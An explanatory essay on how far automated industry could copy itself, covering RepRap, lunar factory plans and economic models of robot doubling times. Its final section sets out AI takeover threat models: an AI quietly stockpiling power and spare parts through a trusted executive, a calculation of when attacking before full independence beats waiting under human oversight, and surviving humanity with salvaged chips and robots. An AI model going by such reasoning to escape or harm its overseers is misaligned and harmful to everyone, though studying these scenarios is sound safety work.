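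RepRap, a 3D printer that began at the University of Bath, by contrast makes many of its own parts but cannot assemble them. Printable plastic parts made up 48 percent of the components in early versions, while RepRap's website gives a figure of 70 percent. *Towards a Self Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, a Bath thesis, estimated that a redesign could raise the share to 67 percent and new printing heads could raise it to 94 percent. The remainder would include motors, heating elements and some electronics. RepRap's list of parts to buy also includes chips, power supplies, bolts and steel rods.

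Someone also has to buy the plastic and assemble the machine. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap – The Replicating Rapid Prototyper* that about 4,500 RepRaps existed after two and a half years. The design spread quickly because thousands of people wanted a cheap printer and were willing to build one.

### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team had a far more ambitious idea, a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and grow. Its robots would melt soil into paving, dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant. Workshops would make parts from the refined materials, and assembly robots would use the parts to expand the factory.

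For parts, the team found a simple condition for full closure. Suppose the first design has *N* kinds of part, and making each kind calls for machines that add *m* new kinds on average. Those new kinds need machines too, so the total is

$$N(1 + m + m^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-m}$$

as long as *m* is less than 1. If *m* is 0.5, the list of parts doubles before it closes, and if *m* is 0.9, it grows tenfold. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never closes. The existing economy makes all its own machines, so the list must close somewhere, but the team concluded that the smallest self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

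For materials, the team could calculate more. The amount of soil needed for a kilogram of product, considering one element at a time, is

$$R = \frac{p}{e\,s}$$

where *p* is the element's share of the product, *s* is its share of the soil, and *e* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93 percent. Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminium, so a machine that was 10 percent aluminium would need only about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram. But the soil has just 14.4 parts per million of copper. A machine that was 1 percent copper would need about 750 kilograms. The same soil can supply every element in turn, so the scarcest one sets the total.

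Freitas and Gilbreath report that a factory could get more than 90 percent of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil for a simplified factory made from 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one made from the 84 elements used in American industry. They suggest that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be more economical.

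*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also favours simple machines made from common minerals, and adds material from asteroids to close the remaining gap. Scarcity would be less of a problem on Earth, where ordinary copper ore is about 350 times richer in copper than lunar soil. But an AI industry is harder to simplify because its chips contain dozens of extremely pure elements.

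### A lunar industry in stages

In a plan first published in 2013, Metzger and colleagues proposed landing a small set of machines instead of a complete factory. The set could not copy itself, but each generation of machines would build a more capable one. The first set would weigh about 7.7 tonnes and include excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would control.

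| Generation | Share of electronics made on the Moon | What Earth still sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Complete machines |
| 2 | None at first, then crude components | Boxes of finished electronics |
| 3 | 90 percent | Chips, and the robots' cameras, computers, motors and sensors |
| 4 | 95 percent | Chips, including those for the first lunar chip-making machines |
| 5 | 99 percent | A small remainder |
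| 6 | 100 percent | Nothing |

Earth would send 12 to 41 tonnes in total over roughly a decade or two, depending on how fast the industry grows. Clark puts the launch cost at $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices for SpaceX's Starship rocket. Metzger and colleagues did not estimate the cost of developing the technology or paying the remote operators, which may be the largest expenses.

The percentages in the table are targets that Metzger and colleagues entered into a spreadsheet, not evidence that a lunar workshop could make 90 percent of its electronics. The plan depends on robots that can build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Metzger and colleagues expected such robots to take another couple of decades to develop.

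The masses in the plan show why designers leave electronics until last. Adding up the first set of machines gives about 390 kilograms of electronics, or 5 percent of the total mass. An industry that imported all its electronics would make 95 percent of its machines' mass but could not build a robot on its own.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, published in October 2026, reaches a related result by modelling a plant that makes 100 tonnes of equipment a year for a settlement away from Earth. At full output, the plant makes every finished product the settlement needs, but each year it still imports 10 tonnes of process materials and about 6 tonnes of support, such as replacement power equipment. Imports fall by 84 percent, but the plant would fail without the remaining imports.

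### Which parts come last

Across these projects, machines first make frames, brackets, paving and other bulky parts. Chips, motors, sensors and precision parts come from outside for much longer. RepRap's limits are mostly physical, since a printer that melts plastic can't make a hard, straight steel rod. Other machines make such rods cheaply, so what one printer can't make is weak evidence of what a network of machines could do. Metzger and colleagues make a similar point about industry in general. A single laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, so no factory would have to reproduce all of its own parts.

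In the space plans, the order depends partly on cost, because importing chips is affordable until the industry is large. An AI system on Earth, by contrast, would start with existing chip factories, where machines already do most of the production work. The last human jobs there might be maintaining the factories and making the obscure valves, mirrors and chemicals those factories need.

Repair is likely to remain difficult in either setting. A production line makes the same part thousands of times, while a repairer has to find out what is wrong with a machine that no longer matches its drawings. The lunar plan by Metzger and colleagues largely avoids the problem by retiring most machines after each generation, which lasts two years in their main case, and by allowing for breakdowns that nobody can fix. An industry can do that with excavators and printers if it can make new ones quickly,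 but doing it with ASML's lithography machines would be ruinous.

Robots might therefore take over most of the working hours in the AI production stack well before they could do without people, as Lee's argument about the last 1 percent of each job also implies. Their remaining dependence on people would be better measured by how long a group of robots could keep itself and a small factory working with a store of spare parts but no human repairers. Sales of humanoids, and even the number of cars they help to build, are poor measures of it.

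## Calculations of how fast an automated industry could copy itself

Several researchers have calculated how quickly robots could multiply if they could do every job in the AI production stack, including repairs. All of their models assume AI that can control machines as well as people can, which no AI system can do yet. The results estimate how fast growth would be after that point and are no evidence of when it will come.

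### From directed workers to machines that copy themselves

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical production to grow in three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work following detailed instructions from AI systems. In the second, autonomous robot factories replace the people and make more machines. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things close to the limits of physics.

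AI-directed labour doesn't require better robots, so it could begin early. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system watch the job and advise them in real time. Forethought estimates that this would roughly double each worker's output, that better-run firms would triple output, and that people who had lost office jobs would double it again by taking up manual work. Together these give a twelvefold increase, which Forethought rounds down to about tenfold.

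Even ten is probably too high. Damon Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues for a much smaller gain from better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average plant, and only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could plausibly fix. That suggests a gain of about 17 percent, whereas Forethought assumes a tripling. Using the smaller gain would lower the total from 12 to just under 5, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

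Workers also need machines and materials. According to the data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, American utilities use 73 percent of their capacity and mines use 85 percent. Even with perfect instructions, workers could get at most about 37 percent more electricity from existing power stations. A tenfold rise in output would require a lot of new equipment, which takes time to build. People would still do the physical work, so this stage makes AI more productive but no less dependent on them. This does not settle how much control AI systems would have over the workers they direct.

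In the robot-factory stage, Forethought imagines many kinds of machine, spread over many factories, that together can make more of every kind, so no single robot has to copy itself. If the technology stays the same, the number of machines doubles at a steady pace. If experience makes robots cheaper to build, the doublings come faster. Forethought looks at how costs have fallen in other industries and concludes that the stock of robots would probably double between one and five times before the doubling time halved.

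This has a surprising consequence. Let *D* be the first doubling time and *k* the number of doublings it takes to halve it. The time needed for all later doublings is

$$kD\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 2kD$$

If the first doubling takes one year, the doubling times add up to six years when *k* is 3, and to two or ten years when *k* is 1 or 5. The calculation implies an infinite number of robots by then, so something has to stop the growth first. Forethought suggests that the limit could be energy. If robots as efficient as the human body used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, there could be about 100 trillion of them.

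Forethought bases its estimate of the greatest possible speed on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests that nanotechnology might allow machines to double in days or weeks. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong objected that machines might double faster than this, because evolution was not under pressure to produce the shortest possible doubling time. But the comparison could also overestimate how fast machines could double, because rats multiply quickly when they have plenty of food that other organisms have already made, whereas a closed industry has to start with ore.

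### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

Forethought estimates the initial speed of robot factories in two ways. One compares the value of a factory's equipment, *K*, with the value the factory adds each year, *V*, which is what it sells minus what it buys from other firms. If all of that added value became new equipment, the factory would reproduce its own equipment in

$$D = \frac{K}{V}$$

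years. Forethought gives figures for American manufacturing in 2022 of $5.4 billion for *K* and $2.6 billion for *V*. These should be trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series put manufacturing's value added that year at $2.668 trillion. The capital figure must also be in trillions, because construction companies alone held $458 billion in fixed assets, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. A figure of $5.4 trillion would be 16 percent of the $33.7 trillion in FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* for all private business, which is plausible. The slip makes no difference to the result, since 5.4 divided by 2.668 is still about two years.

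The original equipment would take two years to produce its own replacement value. If new equipment were put to use as soon as it was finished, the stock would grow by about 49 percent a year, compounded continuously, and double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock wore out and needed replacing each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years.

Forethought lowers its estimate of the doubling time from two years to "roughly 1 year or less" by judgement. Factories can take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, both of which would slow the doubling. But robots can work at night, and Forethought thinks highly capable AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Most of the improvement therefore depends on AI running factories much better than people do, which nobody has shown it can do.

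The other route compares the cost of a robot with the wages it could earn. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night might do three times as much, and twice as much again if it matched the most productive workers, so its work would be worth $240,000. At a cost of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in

$$\frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 0.42 \text{ years}$$

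or five months. Forethought's range of robot costs, $30,000 to $150,000, gives anything from six weeks to seven and a half months.

Forethought then raises this estimate to between one and two years, for two reasons. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, new factories have to recover their cost in that year, which makes this part of a robot's cost ten times larger. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all. Free mental labour from AI might then halve the estimate, bringing it back to about a year.

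Forethought is right to put less weight on the wage calculation. A robot's earnings depend on what people will pay for its work, and wages would fall as robots multiplied. A short payback time shows that investors would want more robots, but a factory can't build them unless somebody is making the bearings and motors. The two calculations are also less independent than they look, since both reach one year only after large adjustments for what AI could do. Forethought's summary gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the end of its appendix gives "a few years".

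### Input-output tables and the fastest possible growth

A robot factory needs electricity, steel and chips, and the industries that supply them need different amounts of equipment. A power station, for instance, needs much more capital for each dollar of annual sales than an assembly plant. A single ratio of capital to sales for manufacturing hides these differences, so Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

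The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The US government surveys businesses every five years to update its tables, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and machinery that each industry owns.

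Von Neumann, who showed how a machine could reproduce, also worked out how fast an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. In such an economy, output has only three uses:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *x* is a list of every industry's annual output. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, such as the coal burned to make steel. *Dx* is the output that replaces worn-out buildings and machines. *B* is the capital each industry needs per dollar of annual output, so *gBx* is the new capital required for the whole economy to grow at the rate *g*. Nothing is left over for households. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the largest *g* for which every industry can supply what the others need, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, points out that this rate is also the highest possible rate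 of profit in an economy that pays no wages.

An economy with two industries is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose one industry makes machines and the other makes materials, including energy, with these requirements for each dollar of annual output:

| Industry | Materials used up each year | Machines installed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Materials | $0.20 | $1.50 |

Machines wear out at 10 percent a year. If the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year, it uses $40 of materials. The materials industry has to supply that and its own needs, so it must produce $50, of which it uses $10 itself. The two industries together need $50 plus $75 of installed machines, or $125. Of the $100 of new machines, $12.50 replaces worn-out ones and $87.50 adds to the stock. The growth rate is therefore

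$$g = \frac{87.5}{125} = 0.70$$

or 70 percent a year, and the economy doubles in almost exactly one year.

The example also shows why real economies grow so much more slowly. Suppose the machine industry spends 80 percent of its effort on cars and washing machines for households. Only $20 of its output then goes to production, and after replacements just $7.50 adds to the stock. Growth falls to 6 percent a year, and doubling takes nearly 12 years. According to Binder, people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. They have little reason to build many more factories because there would be nobody to staff them, a limit that robots would remove.

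### What the American tables give

Binder's full calculation replaces all American workers with robots and computing but keeps the production methods of 2017. The tables track 402 industries, of which the technical version uses 398. The resulting doubling time is about a year, but it depends on how many hours a week the factories run and what else the model includes. The table below converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into years per doubling, and each row adds a complication to the one above.

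| What the model includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to households | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Machinery's share of output would grow from 1.1 percent today to 17 percent, and construction's from under 5 percent to nearly 20. Making robots would account for only 1.4 percent and running data centres for 0.5 percent, because the machines that do the work would cost much less than the plants they work in.

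The tables for other rich countries give similar results, so the answer isn't peculiar to American statistics. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth models of full automation and also found that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, even if the machines didn't improve themselves. The basic result is fairly secure if machines can do all the work.

Some of the inputs matter more than Binder's essay suggests. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 when plants run day and night, whereas Binder writes in the essay that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. Giving up fossil fuels would have a similar effect, lengthening the doubling time to about 17 months with nuclear power or 18 with solar panels and batteries. Commenters objected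 that the four hours of battery storage assumed in the solar case are far too few, and Binder agreed.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers could make up for long lead times by expanding earlier. The reader answered that this assumes money can speed up a very complicated industry. Binder had not studied the question in detail and acknowledged that a larger category in the tables could hide a bottleneck. Another reader suggested that production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up.

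Input-output tables are a poor way to settle this because they measure everything in dollars. ASML's lithography machines are a tiny share of the world's capital, and in the model a tiny share can double as easily as any other. But the output of these machines depends on a few suppliers of mirrors and lasers, each with its own rare skills. If AI systems had those skills, as the model assumes, this objection would be much weaker, but a new mirror plant would still take time to build and tune.

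However, 2017 production methods suit an economy where labour is expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, which robots don't need, and allows industries to return to older methods that used more workers and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill, for example, might suit an economy with abundant robots better than a modern mill with five employees. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Leaving out offices is the safest of them. Returning to old methods is more speculative, because a 1947 product often differs from its modern equivalent.

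### Construction delays and a slow start

The simplest growth formulas treat a machine as productive the moment someone makes it. A factory under construction produces nothing, however, and the delay costs more in a fast-growing economy. In the example with two industries, suppose every new machine takes *L* years to enter service. The machines that start work today are then the ones made *L* years ago, when output was smaller, and the growth rate has to satisfy

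$$g = 0.8\,e^{-gL} - 0.1$$

Without a delay, this gives the earlier growth rate of 70 percent and a doubling time of one year. A six-month delay reduces the rate to 52 percent and raises the doubling time to 1.3 years. With a one-year delay, the figures are 42 percent and 1.6 years, and with a two-year delay they are 32 percent and 2.2 years.

The average delay is shorter than the construction time, because builders don't install everything on the first day. If a factory takes a year to build, its materials sit unused for about six months on average. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most large plants take one to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of about a year and a half even with an average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, so ordinary construction delays slow the doubling but don't prevent it. A two-year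 average delay would allow every building in the economy to take about as long to build as a chip factory does now.

The starting point matters more, because the United States makes few of the machine tools that rapid growth requires and the world has very few capable robots. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition from today's economy while holding household consumption steady. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so small. Electricity grows most slowly because the industry is already large and new power stations need so much capital.

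| Electricity output compared with today | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Construction delays would lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. If plants run day and night, the stock of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. That is a very large increase from recent output. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that production of humanoids was doubling every six months in 2025, but from a tiny base, while production of robotic arms took eight years to double.

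Binder uses a simpler formula to show how little the size of the initial investment matters. Suppose investors put a fraction *s* of national output into an automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate *g*. If an economy needs *v* dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, the automated sector catches up with the existing economy after

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gv}{s}\right)$$

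years. With *s* at 13 percent, roughly the share that the United States now invests in buildings and equipment, the answer in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about five years. With *s* at 0.1 percent, it is about twelve. An investment 130 times smaller costs only seven extra years, because growth soon outweighs the initial sum. But until the sector can make everything itself, the investment has to include the right goods from outside.

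All these times are measured from the point when machines can already do all the work. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder. The person who shared it on a discussion forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

### A model in which physical work takes decades longer

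Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often harder for computers than things people find difficult, such as mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds this into a model of economic growth. In the calibrated model, computers take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years.

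In the model, people and computers can both do a task. If people put in *L* hours and computers put in *Q* operations, the amount of work they complete is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where α is the number of operations that replace one hour of human work. Computers can take over the task entirely once *Q* reaches α*L*. Bara sets α at 10¹⁴ operations for cognitive work and 10²¹ for physical work, which is ten million times more. The supply of computing grows by about 22 percent a year. The wait between the two kinds of automation is then

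$$\frac{\ln(10^{7})}{0.2} \approx 81 \text{ years}$$

No other number in the model affects this gap. Changes to the size of the workforce or the initial supply of computing shift both dates equally. The next table shows the gap in years for other values.

| Operations for physical work, relative to cognitive work | Computing grows 22% a year | Computing doubles every year | Computing grows fivefold a year |
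|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | 23 | 7 | 3 |
| 10,000 times as many | 46 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 million times as many | 81 | 23 | 10 |

Both of Bara's choices lengthen the gap. Bara cites ranges of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations for cognitive tasks and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for physical ones. If the units are the same, the ratio could be anywhere from a hundred to ten million, and the calibration uses ten million. Growth of 22 percent a year is also slow by recent standards. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* estimates that the computing used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, though Epoch expects that to slow, and the world's total supply of computing may not grow as fast as the largest runs.

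The dates are less reliable than the gap between them. Bara begins with a world supply of 10²² operations per year, which a single eight-GPU server of the kind Binder describes performs in about four days. The introduction to Bara's note gives 10²² as the world's capacity without a clear unit of time, and the figure makes more sense per second. If that is corrected and nothing else changes, physical automation would come after about six years, but cognitive automation would have come decades ago. It didn't, so the supply of computing can't have been what held it back. A more realistic workforce would push the dates later again, because the model includes only about 500,000 full-time workers.

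Binder uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second is plausibly enough to match a human brain, with an uncertainty range that spans a factor of 10,000. In the same units, Bara's figure for physical work is about 280 times as high, well beyond the tenfold increase that Binder tested. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder conceded that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially, but expected them to fall quickly.

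At Bara's figure, one of Binder's servers would replace about half a manual worker instead of 130. A server costs about $425,000 including the building, power and cooling, so replacing one worker would take about $900,000 of computing equipment. This would make no sense for a job that pays $70,000 a year. But the two figures differ by a factor of 280, which is only about eight doublings. At Forethought's figure of two years for each doubling in computing per dollar, closing that gap would take 16 years. If algorithms for controlling robots also doubled in efficiency every year, it would take between five and six. Bara's calibration holds these algorithms fixed.

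In another version of the model, no finite amount of computing can automate some physical tasks, so people do them forever and keep a share of the economy's income. Bara assumes this limit without deriving it. Human bodies already do these tasks with a finite brain and about 100 watts of power, so it is hard to see what physical law would rule out a machine doing the same. People might remain cheaper at some tasks for a long time.

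The models cover different periods, so they contradict each other less directly than their headline numbers appear to. Bara estimates how long it will take before computers can do physical work, and doesn't model robots, factories or mines. Binder and Forethought assume AI can already do that work, and calculate how quickly the robots, factories and mines could multiply. Industry could therefore double every year after an 80-year wait. Estimating when machines could do without people requires an estimate of both periods, and for now the wait is much harder to estimate than the growth.

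### Growth with one task in twenty left

Binder argues that growth doesn't require full automation to arrive all at once, which it may never do. If machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people who used to do those 19 can help with the remaining one. Binder calculates that production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and expects that someone would probably have found a way to automate the last task by then.

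The arithmetic is easy to set out. Let *M* be the amount the machines could produce if they had all the human help they wanted, *H* the total hours people work, and *h* the hours of human work in each unit of output. Output is whichever limit is lower:

$$Y = \min\left(M, \frac{H}{h}\right)$$

If *h* falls to a twentieth of its old value, the limit *H/h* is 20 times higher. A 20-fold expansion takes about 4.3 doublings. Based on the figures for electricity, expanding today's economy that much would probably take roughly six to nine years without construction delays, which would give inventors a fair amount of time to work on the last task.

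This formula assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. If the one task in 20 left to people is fetching boxes, nearly everyone can help. If it is aligning the mirrors in a lithography machine, the few people who know how are probably already busy, and the limit hardly rises. Former accountants could train as electricians, but that takes four to five years. The limit therefore depends on the number of people able and willing to do the remaining jobs, divided by the number who do them now.

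Suppose that people refuse to work. *H* is then zero, so *Y* is zero, however large *M* has become. The same would be true if machines did 99 percent of tasks, or 99.9 percent. Each improvement raises the limit on growth, from 20-fold to 100-fold to 1,000-fold, but output without people stays at zero until machines can do every essential task. An industry that still has to buy a small share of essential work from people therefore has closure for growth but not for independence.

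In the economy with two industries, the machine industry could depend completely on people with little effect on its growth rate. Suppose every $100 of machines contains seals that only people can make, and the machine industry trades $1 of its output for them. The growth rate falls from 70 percent to 69.2 percent, which adds about four days to the doubling time. But if people stopped making seals, the industry couldn't finish any new machines. The existing ones would wear out at 10 percent a year, and half would be gone in about seven years.

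If the last human job were clearing faults on the power grid instead of making seals, production could stop within days without people. The percentage of work that people still do doesn't show which case applies.

Growth can increase the number of people an automated industry needs. Suppose machines take over 95 percent of the work. If output stays the same, the industry needs only 5 percent of its old workforce, but if output then grows 20-fold, it needs as many people as before to do the remaining tasks. To reduce the number of people it relied on, an industry would have to automate those tasks faster than it grew. An AI system trying to become independent of people might therefore stay small for a while, or invest in robots and experiments aimed at automating the last human jobs, even where other investments would earn more.

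Small gaps also add up along a supply chain. Globaia's map of AI hardware has 109 stages. If each stage had an independent 95 percent chance of being able to run without people, the chance that all 109 could would be about 0.4 percent. Real stages aren't independent, since one good repair robot could close the gap at many of them. The calculation also treats every stage as essential, although engineers could design around some, for instance by making simpler chips. But it shows how an industry could be 95 percent automated at every stage and still be very unlikely to get from ore to server without people.

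Binder's expectation that the last tasks would soon be automated makes economic sense, because as everything else became cheap, the people who did those tasks could charge more and more, giving companies a strong reason to replace them. *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share (2021)* reaches a more cautious result in a model where robots can make robots. Automation eventually spreads to every sector, but it can do so gradually, because workers keep moving to the jobs where they are still most productive compared with robots. At any date, however distant, there could still be sectors that machines have not taken over. Output in such an economy might double every year while the economy still could not run without a shrinking set of human jobs.

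## Thought experiments on how small a start AI would need

An industry that left even a few essential jobs to people would stop if everyone died, but it might restart if AI systems could learn those jobs before their machines wore out. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether that is possible. The answer determines whether an AI that wanted to outlast humanity would have to automate every essential job first, or could finish doing so afterwards with what people left behind. Nobody can run the experiment, so both sides rely on imagined cases and rough calculations.

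### Everyone dead in the same second

Much of this argument draws on an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he illustrated how completely people would lose a conflict with a powerful enough AI by writing that it would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. He also claimed that such an AI, given a reasonable connection to the outside world, would not find it hard to stop relying on human infrastructure.

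An essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that even if the deaths occurred, the AI would be doomed too in anything like today's world, because it would lose the people who keep the power on, replace broken parts and know how to make chips. According to the essay, AI chips last about five to seven years.

A very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts accepts that possibility but argues that the AI could not be sure without trying, so killing everyone first would risk its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce that risk but not remove it, because most people have such hands and still can't make a chip.

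The AI could test its skills beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. But companies have strong reasons to automate chip factories, as Cotra argued, so they would fund an AI's practice there, and people who saw it would take it for progress. AI Impacts' argument applies better to a full rehearsal, in which the AI would go from ore to finished server without human help, because no business needs one.

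The AI could also persuade or enslave the workers it needs until it has learned their jobs. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to persuade or enslave all the relevant people, who live in many countries, and that this is much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI would have reason to seize the world's resources if it had long-term goals, and that it would then want to survive to pursue them. Without such goals, it would have less reason to attack anyone. The essay does not rule out an AI that destroys itself along with humanity, since some people commit murder and then suicide. Its argument therefore covers an AI that plans sensibly for the long term, but not one that is reckless or mistaken.

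A reader commenting at AI Impacts objects that the essay never considers the problem from the AI's side. An AI that wanted to survive would look for ways around each obstacle, and the reader thinks the essay misses several obvious partial ones. The reader takes it as obvious that an AI would need people for some time, is more interested in how long, and suggests asking how someone with the kind of influence that people may soon give AI could help an AI run without people. The reader's example is the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company. Such an officer could, for instance, approve solar panels, batteries and a large store of spare parts for a data centre, and each purchase would look prudent.

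The essay also drew replies on LessWrong, where it is titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for "transformative AI"). One reply argues that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would plan well enough to have secured its independence already. As in AI Impacts' position, the AI becomes independent before anyone dies. Another reply suggests that the AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or might keep some people alive for generations because that was the most efficient way to expand.

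A third commenter worries about an AI powerful enough to wreck the systems people depend on but too foolish to see that it needs them too. When something breaks, the AI tries to contact the repair staff, and nobody answers. The commenter compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war.

An AI that planned ahead could attack before it owned a chip factory if it thought it could build one later and that waiting was riskier, since people might shut it down or a rival AI might overtake it. Suppose it puts its chance of failing to rebuild industry alone at 30 percent, and full closure is ten years away. If people have a 2 percent chance of stopping it each year, the total risk of waiting is about 18 percent, so waiting is safer. If they have a 5 percent chance each year, the total is about 40 percent, so attacking early is safer. Better oversight could therefore lead an AI to act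 sooner, unless that oversight also made an attack less likely to succeed.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that an AI could rebuild industry from a very small start. He made the argument in an exchange that followed his essay *Foom & Doom 1*, about scenarios in which a small team's AI rapidly becomes superintelligent while using very little computing power. For simplicity, Byrnes supposes that every human dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The AI gains another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and it gains another worker whenever they build a robot from salvaged parts.

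Byrnes sees no reason this set-up must fail soon. Solar cells can work for 30 years. The AI would treat its chips as irreplaceable and keep them clean and cool. It could find usable chips in ordinary houses and, by Byrnes's estimate, hundreds of millions more in large data centres, though that figure seems too high for AI chips alone. One robot could repair another. Students have built remotely controlled robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal without fingers. It would be a long time before the AI population could run a chip industry, but nobody would be left to stop it in the meantime.

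Byrnes's critic had expected the robots and their power supply to break down within weeks or months. The critic predicted that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would lose electricity within two weeks. The critic also thought that AI systems that had not already automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

Byrnes pointed out that the solar panel in the story did not depend on the grid, an assumption the critic had missed. Home solar systems often switch off when the grid fails, but Byrnes thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and other common parts. The critic agreed that an AI with off-grid solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly, and would therefore threaten humanity's existence if its goals were wrong. But the critic had also expected the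 first AI systems of this kind to need more computing than Byrnes did, and the concession does not settle that disagreement.

### What the small start depends on

The estimates differ most on computing. Byrnes assumes roughly one chip for each AI of human ability, including the ability to learn as it works. Some people expect each robot will always need something like 10,000 high-quality chips. A data-centre chip that draws 700 watts around the clock would need about 12 ordinary rooftop panels, plus batteries, if each panel averages 15 percent of its rated 400 watts. Each AI would therefore need about 12 panels under Byrnes's assumption, while a robot that needs 10,000 chips would require nearly 120,000.

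The computing estimates in the growth models are much closer to Byrnes's. Carlsmith's estimate works out to about 16 manual workers per chip, and Bara's much higher estimate to about 16 chips per worker. But no software yet controls a robot as well as a person controls their body, no matter how many chips it runs on, so these figures only suggest how much computing might be enough.

Another doubt concerns copies of copies. A crude robot that builds another from car parts may produce something cruder still, and wear itself out in the process. Suppose the original robot can build five successors before it fails, and a robot in each later generation can build only 80 percent as many as its parent. A robot in generation *n* then builds

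$$5 \times 0.8^{n}$$

successors. The generations grow to about 760 robots in the eighth and then shrink, because each robot no longer manages to replace itself.

This decline is not inevitable. The robots could use the machine tools that people had left behind, and people originally made precise tools with less precise ones. The AI could also begin with factory-made humanoids, of which tens of thousands already exist.

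Accidents would be most dangerous at the beginning. Suppose each of two robots has a 10 percent chance of breaking down in any month, and a working robot always repairs a broken one before the next month begins. Both will break down in the same month 1 percent of the time, which gives the AI an 11 percent chance of losing its whole workforce within a year. With four robots, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. A fire, flood or software fault could still disable all of them at once if they stayed in one place.

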